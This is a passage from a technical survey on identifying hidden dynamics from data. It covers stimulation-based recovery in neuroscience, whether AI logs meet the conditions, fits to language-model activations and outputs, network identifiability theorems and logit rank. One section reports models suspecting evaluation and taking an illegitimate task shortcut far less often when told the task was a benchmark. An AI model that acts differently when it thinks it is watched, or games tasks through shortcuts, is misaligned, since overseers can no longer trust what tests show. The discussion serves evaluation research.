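where x is the hidden state, g its unknown rule of motion, u the known stimulation, B the unknown map from stimulation to hidden variables, and ε Gaussian process noise. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of mₜ is 0 if the stimulation acts on that hidden variable and 1 if not, so a stimulated variable takes a value unrelated to its past. The instruments record a function f of the state, with measurement noise.

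The theorem states how far two models can differ if they predict the same data under every stimulation. The first of the three steps in its proof removes the measurement noise, whose form the investigator must know.

The second step uses the process noise to limit changes of coordinates. Suppose a rival model describes the same system with hidden variables ψ(x). Write x for the present state and x′ for the next. For the two models to give the same probabilities, they must satisfy

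Q⁻¹G(x) = Ψ(x′)ᵀ Q̂⁻¹ Ĝ(ψ(x)) Ψ(x)

Here Q and Q̂ are the covariances of the noise in the two models, and G, Ĝ and Ψ are the matrices of slopes of the true rule, the rival rule and ψ. The left side doesn't involve x′, so Ψ(x′) must be the same everywhere and ψ must be a linear map plus a shift, ψ(x) = Mx + c. A curved change of coordinates, such as cubing a variable, would make the size of the noise depend on the state, but in the model that size is constant.

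The third step uses the stimulation. If a stimulation acts on true variable j but not on rival variable i, or the reverse, then the entry of M that connects them must be zero. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some stimulation acts on exactly one of the two, then each rival variable corresponds to a single true variable, apart from its scale, zero point and place in the list. Four stimulation channels could in principle separate a dozen hidden variables, provided each variable responds to a different combination of channels.

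The assumptions are demanding:

- The number of hidden variables must be right, and the noise must be Gaussian with constant covariance.
- Every hidden state must be possible under every stimulation.
- A noise-free reading at a single moment must determine the whole hidden state.

The last condition excludes a pendulum when only its angle is measured. It also excludes Qian's chain, where the activity of 5% of the neurons does not determine the activity of the rest.

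The team tested the method on simulations that met these conditions, with no measurement noise. One was the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a two-variable simplification of the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The fitted hidden variables had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones during new sequences of stimulation. The training procedure set small entries of B to zero, which encourages each channel to act on few variables. Without this step, the correlation was 0.74.

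They also simulated the three accounts of decision-making described at the start. With stimulation, the nonlinear model recovered the motion in all three. A linear version merged the two stable states of the third account into one, so stimulation did not make up for the wrong class of model. The published pictures show whichever of ten training runs came closest to the simulated system's true motion. Nobody could choose a run this way for a real brain, because its true motion is unknown.

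As the researchers increased stimulation of the system with two stable states from none to about 600 pulses, recovery of the hidden variables rose from near chance to near perfect. The standard check, which tests whether a model can reproduce a recording it has been shown in full, gave high scores even when recovery had failed. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) likewise calls such reconstruction an unreliable guide to the underlying dynamics. In a harder check, the model had to make forecasts from only an initial state and the later stimulation, and their accuracy closely tracked its recovery of the hidden variables.

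On this evidence, the method can recover hidden states, their equations of motion and therefore the influences among the hidden variables, up to the changes of scale and zero point that the theorem allows. It doesn't show which physical parts those variables represent. Tolle and colleagues also applied it to electrical stimulation of monkey and human brains. When one patient's brain was stimulated at a site where the training data included no stimulation, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the recordings, compared with 0.37 for the linear version. The brain's true mechanism is unknown, so this tests only prediction. Real stimulation may also fail to override a variable's past completely.

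The choice of stimulation matters as well as the amount. In the brain simulations, pulses of varied strength and irregular timing gave better recovery than the same number of identical, regular ones. In *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 neurons whose activity followed three hidden variables linked in a chain, the kind of circuit that Qian and colleagues found easy to mistake for a line attractor. After each stimulation, their program updated its model, then stimulated a pattern to which the model was especially sensitive. In the most strongly chained circuit, the program needed about 19 stimulations to match the accuracy of 1,000 random ones. However, all 100 neurons were recorded, and the researchers used the true positions of the hidden variables to score the results.

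### What separated success from failure

Intervening on a system was not always enough to identify its mechanism. Half of the Hodgkin–Huxley study used voltage clamp, which sets the voltage from outside. But no experiment set a gate independently of the voltage, so the gate m still followed the voltage closely and the data contained little evidence of its speed. Tolle and colleagues simulated pulses that acted on the hidden variables separately and broke up combinations that the system would otherwise have maintained. In the fish study, nobody intervened on the second layer during the recordings, but the wiring description substituted for that intervention by ruling out the shortcut in advance.

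The successful tests also had records of the whole state at each moment, and a class of models that included the true mechanism or a close approximation to it. The fitted mechanism was wrong when 95% of the neurons were missing, or when a linear model had to represent two stable states. In these comparisons, better prediction reliably meant better recovery of the mechanism only when the forecasts covered interventions on the variables in question.

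## Whether logs of AI systems meet the assumptions

Logs of AI systems meet some conditions for successful reconstruction better than recordings of a bead or a brain do, but they meet others much worse.

Whether logs meet the assumptions depends largely on the kind of system. The comparison below covers language models, the tool-using agents built on them, and *recurrent agents*. A recurrent agent is a network that carries a list of numbers from each step to the next as a memory and combines it with the latest observation to choose an action.

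| Condition | Recurrent agent | Language model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains the whole state | No, but a candidate model can recompute the memory | Yes, if the log has the full context | Seldom, since the outside world is part of the state |
| The noise is Gaussian | Sometimes, if the actions are continuous | No, it comes from drawing tokens | No, and the tools add noise of unknown form |
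| Outputs don't affect later inputs | No | No | No |
| The rule stays the same | Yes, unless training continues | Yes, for one version and one sampling rule | Often not, since the tools change too |
| The data cover the situations of interest | Possibly, in a small environment | No | No |

### Missing parts of the state

With the weights and temperature fixed, a language model's state is its context, the text so far. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) note that the context can reach around a million tokens, and that the network reduces it to a list of typically 1,000 to 10,000 numbers before computing the logits.

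*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process with a different state, made up of the intermediate results that the model stores for every earlier token in every layer. This state is far larger than the text, but anyone with the weights can compute it from the text, so it adds no information to a complete log.

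One small exception is that rounding, and the way a processor groups requests into batches, can change a model's output, according to evidence cited in *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026). The same context can therefore have slightly different logits on different occasions, which matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In their own experiments, Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and followed the resulting runs. Neighbouring runs separated in sudden jumps, as one would expect if they stayed close until a near-tie produced different tokens.

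In practice, incomplete logs are a bigger problem. A log may leave out the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text), the model's written reasoning, notes saved from earlier conversations or the results of tool calls. Suppose a model repeatedly recommends either product A or product B in each conversation. In half of all conversations, a hidden instruction makes the probability of recommending A 0.9, and in the other half a different instruction makes it 0.1. Given the instruction, the recommendations within a conversation are independent. In the visible log, the model recommends A 82% of the time after recommending A, and 18% of the time after recommending B. An analyst would conclude that the model tends to repeat its earlier recommendations, but editing those recommendations would not change later ones. The persistent hidden cause in the section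 on causes produced the same kind of error.

A recurrent agent's log has a different gap, because it records observations and actions but not the agent's memory. If an agent sees a red or green lamp, walks down a corridor for 20 steps and then turns left or right according to the colour, the log doesn't show the memory that links the lamp to the turn. But this memory usually changes by a fixed rule, without random noise, so a program can calculate it at each step for any candidate model from the initial memory and the logged observations and actions. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the candidate gives to the logged actions. No filter is necessary unless the log begins after the lamp has gone out.

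But the theorem of Tolle and colleagues relied on Gaussian kicks to the hidden variables to rule out curved changes of coordinates. If a memory h receives no kicks, an analyst can replace it with ψ(h) for any invertible function ψ, adjust the rest of the model to match, and get the same probability for every possible log. Only knowledge of the network's design would limit the choice of ψ.

A tool-using agent's state includes databases and websites that no log records in full. But a log that contains every tool result exactly as the agent received it has everything the agent's policy could use. Such a log is enough to study how the agent responds to its inputs, but not to predict its next inputs.

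### Random draws of tokens

A complete transcript records a language model's process noise exactly, with no measurement noise, which is a large advantage over the bead.

Token draws also have no separate noise strength to estimate, whereas the bead's drift and diffusion were two unknowns. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the variance of whether the first token appears is 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.22, which follows from the probabilities. To compute the likelihood, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities that a candidate model gives to the tokens that appeared. The Gaussian formulas don't apply here.

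Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that developers train language models by maximising this product over their training text. An investigator who maximised it over a large class of networks would therefore be training a second language model to imitate the first. Like the network that learned the planets' orbits, the second model could predict well but work differently inside from the first.

If the temperature is unknown, no log can determine the scale of the logits, because logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 at a temperature of 2. An analyst also needs about 1,800 draws from the same context to estimate a probability of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.01, and ordinary conversations rarely repeat a context even once.

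The sampling rule may also differ from the one the investigator assumes. Ji and colleagues built InferenceGuard, a system that steers a model's output without changing its weights. It scores possible continuations with a small separate network and favours those that do the task within a safety budget. Each unsafe step uses up part of the budget, so the remaining budget becomes part of the state. The logged tokens therefore no longer follow the model's own softmax. An investigator who assumed that they did would wrongly attribute the safer output to the weights, even if the fitted probabilities were accurate for the system as a whole.

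### When actions shape later inputs

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and a language model's earlier replies affect what the user asks. This feedback does no harm if the log contains everything that the agent received. Write aₜ for the agent's action at step t and oₜ for its observation. The probability of the whole log is then

∏ P(aₜ | what the agent had received) × ∏ P(oₜ₊₁ | what had happened so far)

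The first product depends on the agent's policy, and the second on the environment. When an investigator compares two candidate policies, the second product is the same for both and cancels out, even if the environment is complicated and unknown. The cancellation requires the policy and the environment to be independent under the prior.

Feedback does cause bias when it combines with a missing input. Suppose an agent manages the stock of many warehouses. Write x for today's surplus over a standard level. The agent changes the stock by

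a = −0.5(x − g)

where g is a target that the local manager has put in the system prompt. Tomorrow's surplus is x + a plus a random change in demand with variance 1. The targets average zero across the warehouses and have a variance of 4.

If the log omits the target g, a straight-line fit to the pooled data from all the warehouses gives a = −0.125x, so the agent seems to correct an eighth of any surplus when it really corrects half of its distance from the target. This happens because the agent has already brought the stock close to the target, so a large surplus is usually one it was aiming for. If someone else had set the stock levels at random, omitting g would only have scattered the points around a line with the correct slope of −0.5. Recording g removes the error, and so does fitting each warehouse separately, provided that its target doesn't change.

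Feedback can also hide what the actions do. Suppose every target is zero, so a is always exactly −0.5x. The expected surplus then halves each day. The log would fit equally well if the agent's orders had no effect and surpluses halved by themselves. If the orders varied at random around −0.5x, the two explanations would make different predictions. Sampling tokens at random can supply this variation, so an agent that always takes its most probable action can be harder to assess from logs than one that acts with some randomness.

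### Changes in the rule

Many apparent changes in an AI system's rule are changes in its state. For example, the same weights give different probabilities when a conversation gets longer or a new note enters the agent's memory. These changes cause no difficulty if the log records them. An update to the weights does change the rule, and so does a change to a system prompt that the log omits.

A small experiment shows the effect of mixing versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older version took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The newer version took it in 34% without the line and 7% with it. A log with equal numbers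 of runs from each version would show rates of about 46% and 30%, so the line would appear to reduce use of the shortcut by 16 percentage points, when the actual reduction was 4 points for the older version and 27 for the newer one.

peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. The arithmetic of pooling applies to any log that spans an update, however. The earlier method of widening the posterior between time windows suits coefficients that change gradually, like those of the heart. An update happens all at once, so the simplest remedy is to split the log at that date, if the investigator knows it.

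### Situations missing from the log

The bead returned to almost the same position thousands of times, so the analyst could average over those visits. A conversation never returns to an earlier state, because its context keeps growing. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. Each new conversation does start afresh, so a company may have millions of separate runs from the same system prompt, but these cover only a tiny part of what users might write. Any inference about new contexts therefore depends on assumptions about how the model generalises, just as predictions for the unseen valley of the Duffing system depended on the library of terms.

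Logs may contain no examples of a rare behaviour even if they cover the situations in which it can occur. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a customer's files in each conversation, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 conversations will contain no example.

Safety tests have a more particular gap, since they are meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

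Suppose a log of 1,000 such runs contained no failures. If suspicion did not affect behaviour, a flat prior would give a posterior with 95% of its probability on failure rates below 0.3%. If suspicion did affect behaviour, only the 40 runs without it would be evidence about unsuspecting behaviour, and the limit would be about 7%. Even this limit assumes that every suspicion left a trace and that those 40 runs resemble ordinary use.

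*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not affect its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that the model was treating its situation as a test and that this was shaping a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that the published results give little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

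An investigator can measure that effect only by changing the cue while keeping the task the same, as peralice did. In that experiment, the newer Fable model took shortcuts almost five times as often without the benchmark line as with it. The task was an obvious test even without the line, so the comparison doesn't show how often the model takes shortcuts in ordinary work.

### A fit to internal activations

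The true rule for a language model is a function with billions of weights, and nobody can compute a posterior over all of them from a log. Researchers who want equations of motion therefore fit much smaller models to a summary of the system. The closest attempt to the methods in this field, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025), used internal activations rather than logged behaviour.

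They had eight language models write out their reasoning on standard question sets, and recorded the activations of the final layer at the end of each sentence. The data came to about 9,800 trajectories with 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next, or roughly four steps per trajectory. The 40 directions in which the activations varied most held about half the variance. With h for the activations, their model is

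hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M_z Vᵀhₜ + b_z) + ε

Vᵀ reduces the activations to 40 numbers, and V turns the result back into activations. The label z indicates which of four *regimes* the system is in. Each regime has its own matrix M, offset b and Gaussian noise ε, and the system switches between regimes at random with fixed probabilities. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the model by maximum likelihood, alternating between estimating the regimes and estimating the coefficients. On trajectories not used for fitting, its one-step-ahead predictions had an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear model.

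The state in this model is incomplete because h describes only the last token of a sentence, while the next sentence depends on the stored results for every earlier token. Two texts can therefore end with similar activations and continue differently. The noise term also has to represent the effect of all the token draws in a sentence after they have passed through the whole network. Its distribution may not be simple, and neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution matched the residuals of the single linear model.

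Carson and Reisizadeh take the several peaks in those leftovers as evidence of distinct regimes, which they interpret as phases of reasoning such as breaking down a problem or getting stuck in a loop. But their filtering may have contributed to the peaks. They discarded steps below a certain size before fitting, and removing the small steps from a single one-dimensional Gaussian leaves two peaks, though the effect would probably be weaker in many dimensions. Combining data from different language models could also produce clusters.

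The score of 0.51 also needs a baseline. The linear regression predicts the change in activations from one sentence to the next. If successive activations were unrelated, each scattered around the same average with variance s², the changes would have variance 2s², and the tendency to return to the average would account for half of it. Unrelated activations would therefore score 0.5 if R² measures the share of variance explained in the changes. The improvement to 0.68 is better evidence of structure, provided that the program estimated each regime without using later sentences. The paper defines the regime probabilities that way, but it also mentions forward–backward inference, which normally uses later data too.

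The transfer tests applied the fitted equations to different questions and different language models. R² was 0.69 to 0.74 with the same model and questions, and 0.60 to 0.66 with the same model and different questions, so the fit captured something stable about how that model's activations move. When equations from one family of models were applied to another, R² was only 0.28 to 0.48. Carson and Reisizadeh say these transferred equations often beat a linear model without regimes, but they don't give the figures.

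The low scores are hard to interpret because activations in different networks have no common coordinates, so transfer could be poor even between two networks that follow the same procedure. Good transfer within one model also doesn't show that the four regimes are parts of its mechanism, since any stable statistical pattern in its activations would transfer too.

In a case study, the researchers inserted misleading prompts into some conversations to make two language models accept false claims about subjects such as vaccination. They collected about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences each. At each sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true, and used the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" as a belief score. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. A version with three regimes predicted whether a model would end up accepting the claim with 88% accuracy for one model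 and 85% for the other. It is unclear how much better this was than simpler methods, because the paper gives the R² of its linear comparison as about 0.45 in one place and 0.33 to 0.35 in another.

The misleading prompts were real interventions, so comparing conversations with and without them provides evidence that they changed the models' answers. The fitted equations don't explain how. Carson and Reisizadeh simulated a misleading prompt by adding a fixed displacement to the activations. They had estimated this displacement from conversations that contained such prompts, and the simulations matched the timing and size of the observed shifts in belief. The rapid shifts disappeared when they removed the displacement, which shows that the simulation needed it. Researchers could test the mechanism by moving a real model's activations into the third regime without a misleading prompt and checking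 whether its answers change as the equations predict.

Carson and Reisizadeh's results are therefore evidence of prediction and of an approximate equation of motion for a summary of the state. Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) state a similar limit in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They describe activations as if they moved through a landscape of valleys, and measure how smoothly they move and how tightly they cluster. These measures predicted aspects of text quality in 1,080 runs, but the researchers say that nobody can derive the landscape from the weights.

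### A fit to outputs alone

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, came closer to working with behaviour only. By "drift" they mean the gradual departure of a model from its instructions during a conversation, not the deterministic part of its motion. In one task, a language model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user pushed it to be more conversational and to add personal anecdotes. At each of eight turns, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the model's token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then fitted

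Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

and read a negative b as a restoring force that keeps the conversation near an equilibrium. Rearranging the equation shows that a fraction 1 + b of any deviation carries over to the next turn. The published slopes give these values:

| Model | Reminders of the task | Slope b | Fraction carried over | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
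| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 0.54 |

If the divergence at each turn were an independent draw around a constant, with no restoring force, the slope would be about −1 and R² about 0.5. Three of the six slopes are very close to −1. The last slope probably reflects the shortage of data, since an eight-turn record contains only seven changes. Taken literally, it describes an unstable system, in which a deviation of 1 becomes −1.4 at the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0. The results show no runaway growth in the divergence within eight turns, but they are not good evidence of a restoring force.

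The reminders are more informative because they were interventions. In a second set of conversations, where the models played customers of a shop or an airline, restating the goal at two points reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models tested. In the rewriting task, the results were mixed, and the estimated equilibrium for the 70B model rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

A single number like D cannot serve as the state of a conversation. A reply that is too informal and a reply that is too long could be equally far from the reference but might lead to different replies at the next turn. The calculation also requires token probabilities, which a text log doesn't contain.

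Text alone is sometimes enough to predict a model's later output. Jaca and colleagues mention an experiment in which language models repeatedly paraphrased a text, and the results settled into a repeating cycle. If each paraphrase depends only on the one before, and the program always takes the most probable token, then a text that recurs exactly must start the same cycle again. An observer could then predict every later paraphrase without knowing anything about the weights, but many different networks could produce the same cycle.

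## What input–output behaviour reveals about a neural network's internals

An investigator who can test every possible input can learn much more about a network's internals than one who has only a log of its inputs and outputs. For some kinds of neural network, the complete input–output behaviour determines the weights almost entirely.

### When function determines form

Albertini and Sontag proved the best-known result of this kind in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). It covers recurrent networks that obey

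dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu)

y = Cx

where x lists the activity of the neurons, u is the input and y the output. The matrices A, B and C contain the weights. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The network starts at rest, with no process noise or measurement noise.

If two such networks share the same σ and respond identically to every input signal, then, except for special choices of weights, they must have the same number of neurons and the same weights. The only possible differences are the order of the neurons and, if σ is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), a reversal of the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron.

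Input–output behaviour constrains the internals of a linear system far less, since any invertible change of hidden coordinates preserves its outputs. A network of 10 neurons with an odd σ has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent descriptions, but they differ only in the neurons' labels and signs. All of them have the same connections between neurons, so in this case behaviour determines the mechanism.

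A single neuron with no feedback shows why nonlinearity helps identify a network's weights. If its input weight is b, its output weight is c and the input stays at μ, its output settles at cσ(bμ). If σ were linear, only the product bc would matter, so a neuron with b = 1 and c = 2 would behave exactly like one with b = 2 and c = 1. With tanh, their outputs at μ = 1 are 1.52 and 0.96. Since tanh z = z − z³/3 + …, two neurons that give the same output at every μ must have the same bc and the same b³c. They therefore have the same b², so their values of b can differ only in sign.

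The proof for many neurons has a similar structure:

1. Weak inputs keep every neuron on the nearly straight part of its curve. The networks then behave like linear systems, and linear theory provides a matrix T that converts the hidden state of one into that of the other.
2. Strong inputs reach the curved part, where T must still convert one state into the other. If T links a neuron in one network to a neuron in the other, the slopes of their response curves must match at every input. This forces their input weights to be equal, apart from sign.
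3. No two neurons in the same network have equal input weights apart from sign, so T can link each neuron to only one counterpart. That leaves only reordering and changes of sign.

The third step relies on one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also requires that every neuron receive every input directly, that the inputs can affect every part of the linearised network, and that every part can be inferred from the outputs. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy all these conditions with probability one.

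Albertini and Sontag also show that if σ is analytic with a bounded slope, one well-chosen input signal is enough, however briefly it lasts, and almost any random signal would work. This result assumes that the output is measured perfectly. The two neurons above are easy to tell apart at μ = 1, but at μ = 0.1 their outputs are nearly equal, at 0.199 and 0.197. The paper leaves open how noise affects the result, how much data is needed and how to design an algorithm.

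### Networks that move in steps and networks with many layers

A similar theorem holds in discrete time, as Albertini and Sontag show in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, but there it is not enough for an odd, analytic activation function to be nonlinear. It must also not be a polynomial. To see the problem, take σ(z) = z + z³. Then

σ(3z) = 4σ(2z) − 5σ(z)

so one neuron with an input weight of 3 has the same immediate effect on the output as two neurons with input weights of 2 and 1. For tanh, no such identity exists.

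Feedforward networks pass signals through a series of layers without feedback. Charles Fefferman proved that for tanh networks of any depth, the network's function determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights, up to order and sign. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, explain that the proof extends this function to complex numbers, where the arrangement of its singularities encodes the network's whole design. But Fefferman assumed that no weight or bias is zero, and Vlačić and Bölcskei note that practitioners would hardly consider such a network typical.

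Vlačić and Bölcskei looked for the weakest condition under which a network can be identified from its input–output behaviour. Any such condition has to exclude *clones*, which are neurons in the same layer with identical incoming weights and biases. If two clones have outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.5, changing these to 0.1 and 0.7 gives exactly the same output. They constructed activation functions for which excluding clones is enough. These functions can be made arbitrarily close to tanh or other standard curves, but the theorem doesn't cover the standard curves themselves.

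It fails for one of them, the clipped ReLU, which equals z between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range. For every z,

σ(z) − ½σ(2z) − ½σ(2z − 1) = 0

so three neurons, none of them clones, can cancel each other completely. An engineer could attach this trio to the output of any network and obtain a new network that always outputs zero, whatever the original one computed. Yet there are functions within a millionth of the clipped ReLU for which the theorem holds. With those functions the different networks have different outputs in principle, but the differences may be far too small to measure.

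With the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z), doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged, so the weights are identifiable at best up to scale. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues, 2021) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and direct connections from input to output. Each hidden neuron makes the output bend along a line or plane in input space, and the position of the bend reveals the neuron's incoming weights.

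Input–output behaviour doesn't reveal the sign of a neuron's incoming weights. Because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), a change in the direct connections can offset reversing the signs of all those weights. Bagherian and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that all the weights into the hidden layer are positive or zero, as a biologist could if they knew those connections were excitatory. In their simulations of retinal circuits, a standard fitting method recovered the weights only when given their signs.

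### What large trained networks lack

These theorems require a known architecture, no redundant units, and exact responses to all inputs. None of these conditions fully holds when an outsider examines a large language model.

The theorems compare networks within one family, but an outsider may not know a commercial model's design in detail. The theorems also cover much simpler designs than the transformer. Some parts of a transformer can have the same freedom as a linear system. In the basic design, attention compares two tokens using the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product, and therefore every output, unchanged.

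Redundancy is common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites pruning studies suggesting that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. Near-clones make the weights almost as hard to recover as exact clones do. Suppose two tanh neurons have input weights of 1 and 1.01. Moving 0.1 of outgoing weight from one to the other changes the output by at most 0.00045. The weights are identifiable under the theorem, but an investigator would have to measure the output to about four decimal places to detect the change.

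Exact responses are also hard to obtain because, as the previous section described, rounding and batching can slightly change the logits for the same context. The proof for recurrent networks also relies on varying the input continuously and taking derivatives, but a user of a language model can only replace one token with another. The theorems don't rule out that two different transformers could agree on every text, though none of this proves that they could.

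### The logit rank of a language model

An investigator without access to a language model's weights can still ask how simple a system could be while reproducing the model's outputs. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) use a table of logits to answer this question in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*.

The table describes an invented model that can only answer "yes" or "no". Each row is a *history*, the text so far, and each column is a *future*, some text that might follow it. Each entry is the logit of "yes", centred so that the logits of the two answers average zero.

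| History | "Was the food good?" | "Was the service good?" | "Would you go back?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was superb." | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "The service was good." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The food was superb but the service was poor." | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A logit of 2 means that the model answers "yes" 98% of the time. Logits of 1, 0 and −1 correspond to 88%, 50% and 12%. The *rank* of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by weighting and adding. The last row here equals the first minus the second, so this table has rank 2. Two numbers, one for food and one for service, therefore summarise everything about a history that affects these answers.

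The full table has a row for every possible history and a column for every combination of a future and a next token. A model has *logit rank* d if no part of this table has rank above d.

A transformer's design guarantees that its next-token logits have low rank. The last layer computes them by multiplying a list of perhaps a few thousand activations by a matrix, so the logits for any number of prompts have a rank no greater than the length of that list. Golowich and colleagues cite earlier work that used this fact to recover the last layer of a commercial model through queries. Outputs can therefore reveal some facts about a transformer's internals. The design doesn't guarantee low rank over longer futures, which is a separate property.

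### An equivalent switched system

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank of at most d at every point in the text exactly when the following system can produce its outputs:

zₜ is drawn from softmax(Bₜxₜ₋₁)

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁, with A chosen by the token zₜ and the position t

The state x is a list of d numbers. Each token multiplies x by its own matrix, so every update is linear, but the update rule depends on the token. In the restaurant example, x would contain the scores for food and service. If each question were a single token, "Would you go back?" would multiply x by a matrix that adds the two scores, and B would turn the sum into logits for "yes" and "no".

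One direction of the proof is immediate, because each later token multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so every later logit is a weighted sum of the same d numbers. The other direction starts with d histories whose rows give every other row as a weighted sum. The weights for a history's row serve as its state. Adding a token to the history selects the columns whose futures begin with that token, which changes the weights linearly.

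Real models have this structure only approximately. For OLMo-7b, an open language model, the singular values of the table, which measure how much each dimension contributes, fell roughly as i^(−0.536), where i is the position in the list. If the exponent is above 0.5, then for any given accuracy there is a fixed rank that achieves it, however large the table becomes. But 0.536 is only just above that threshold, and by a rough calculation, if the power law continued indefinitely, accounting for 90% of the table's squared size would take a rank in the tens of trillions. The exponent for a smaller OLMo model before training was 0.374, so training produces the structure.

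Despite this slow decay, the approximation is good enough to have practical effects. In one experiment, the team wrote a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated prompts made of randomly shuffled tokens. To find the weights, they first had to query the model on the target prompt followed by shuffled text. They then generated 15-token continuations of the target by querying the model only on the shuffled prompts and combining the logits. The results were closer to the model's true output than the baselines were, including a version of the model from partway through training.

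### Samples can be hopeless where queries are easy

A simple equivalent system isn't always easy to find. One example is the *noisy parity* problem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 random bits and then one final bit. The final bit is 1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but it is wrong 10% of the time. Models with a logit rank of 2 can produce such sequences, because the state only has to track whether the number of ones in the subset so far is odd or even.

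A few thousand samples contain enough information to determine the subset, since the right subset predicts 90% of the final bits and any wrong one predicts about half. Finding it is hard because there are about 10³⁰¹ subsets, and accuracy doesn't improve as a guess gets closer: a subset that is wrong in only one position still predicts about half of the bits. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method for finding the right subset exists. A Bayesian posterior would put almost all its probability on that subset, so the model is identifiable from passive data, but nobody knows how to compute the posterior in a reasonable time.

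The problem becomes easy if queries return logits. The investigator asks for the final logit after 1,000 zeros, then changes one position at a time to 1. The logit changes sign exactly when that position belongs to the subset, so 1,001 queries are enough to identify the subset.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give an algorithm that works for any model with low logit rank, in a time that grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary and the length of the text. In outline, it repeats these steps:

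1. For each position in the text, choose a set of basis histories whose rows can approximate the rest, judging by a small set of test futures.
2. Draw a text from the model. At each position, use linear programming to write the current history's row as a weighted sum of the basis rows, with limits on the size of the weights.
3. Draw new futures and check whether the weighted sum predicts their logits. If it fails on one, add that future to the test set and start again.

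The limits in step 2 stop small errors from growing exponentially with the length of the text. The process must end because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier test futures missed, and in a space of d dimensions this can happen only about d times at each position, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting program generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model.

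A simplified version, run on a very small language model trained on children's stories, produced readable but odd sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

The guarantee doesn't yet extend to the larger models that Golowich and colleagues measured. They built a table for OLMo2-1b from 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens each, and approximated it with matrices of rank 5 to 500. The average error fell as roughly d^(−0.1), where d is the rank. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in rank reduces the error by only 37%, and halving it requires about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires the error to fall as d^(−C) for a sufficiently large constant C, and they acknowledge this gap. The error hardly changed when they used only a half or a quarter of the table, which is more encouraging because it suggests that the error wouldn't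 grow much in a larger one.

Even a perfect match would not show that the language model works like the switched system, because different mechanisms can generate nearly the same text. A transformer's attention uses all the earlier tokens, whereas the switched system keeps one short list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix at each step. The model that the learning algorithm produces could also generate nearly the same text, but it solves a linear program before each token and need not be a switched system of the same rank.

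The linear relations between histories also partly carried over from one language model to another. At least some of the structure must therefore come from something the models share, such as the language they learned, and that part can't show how one model's internals differ from another's.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

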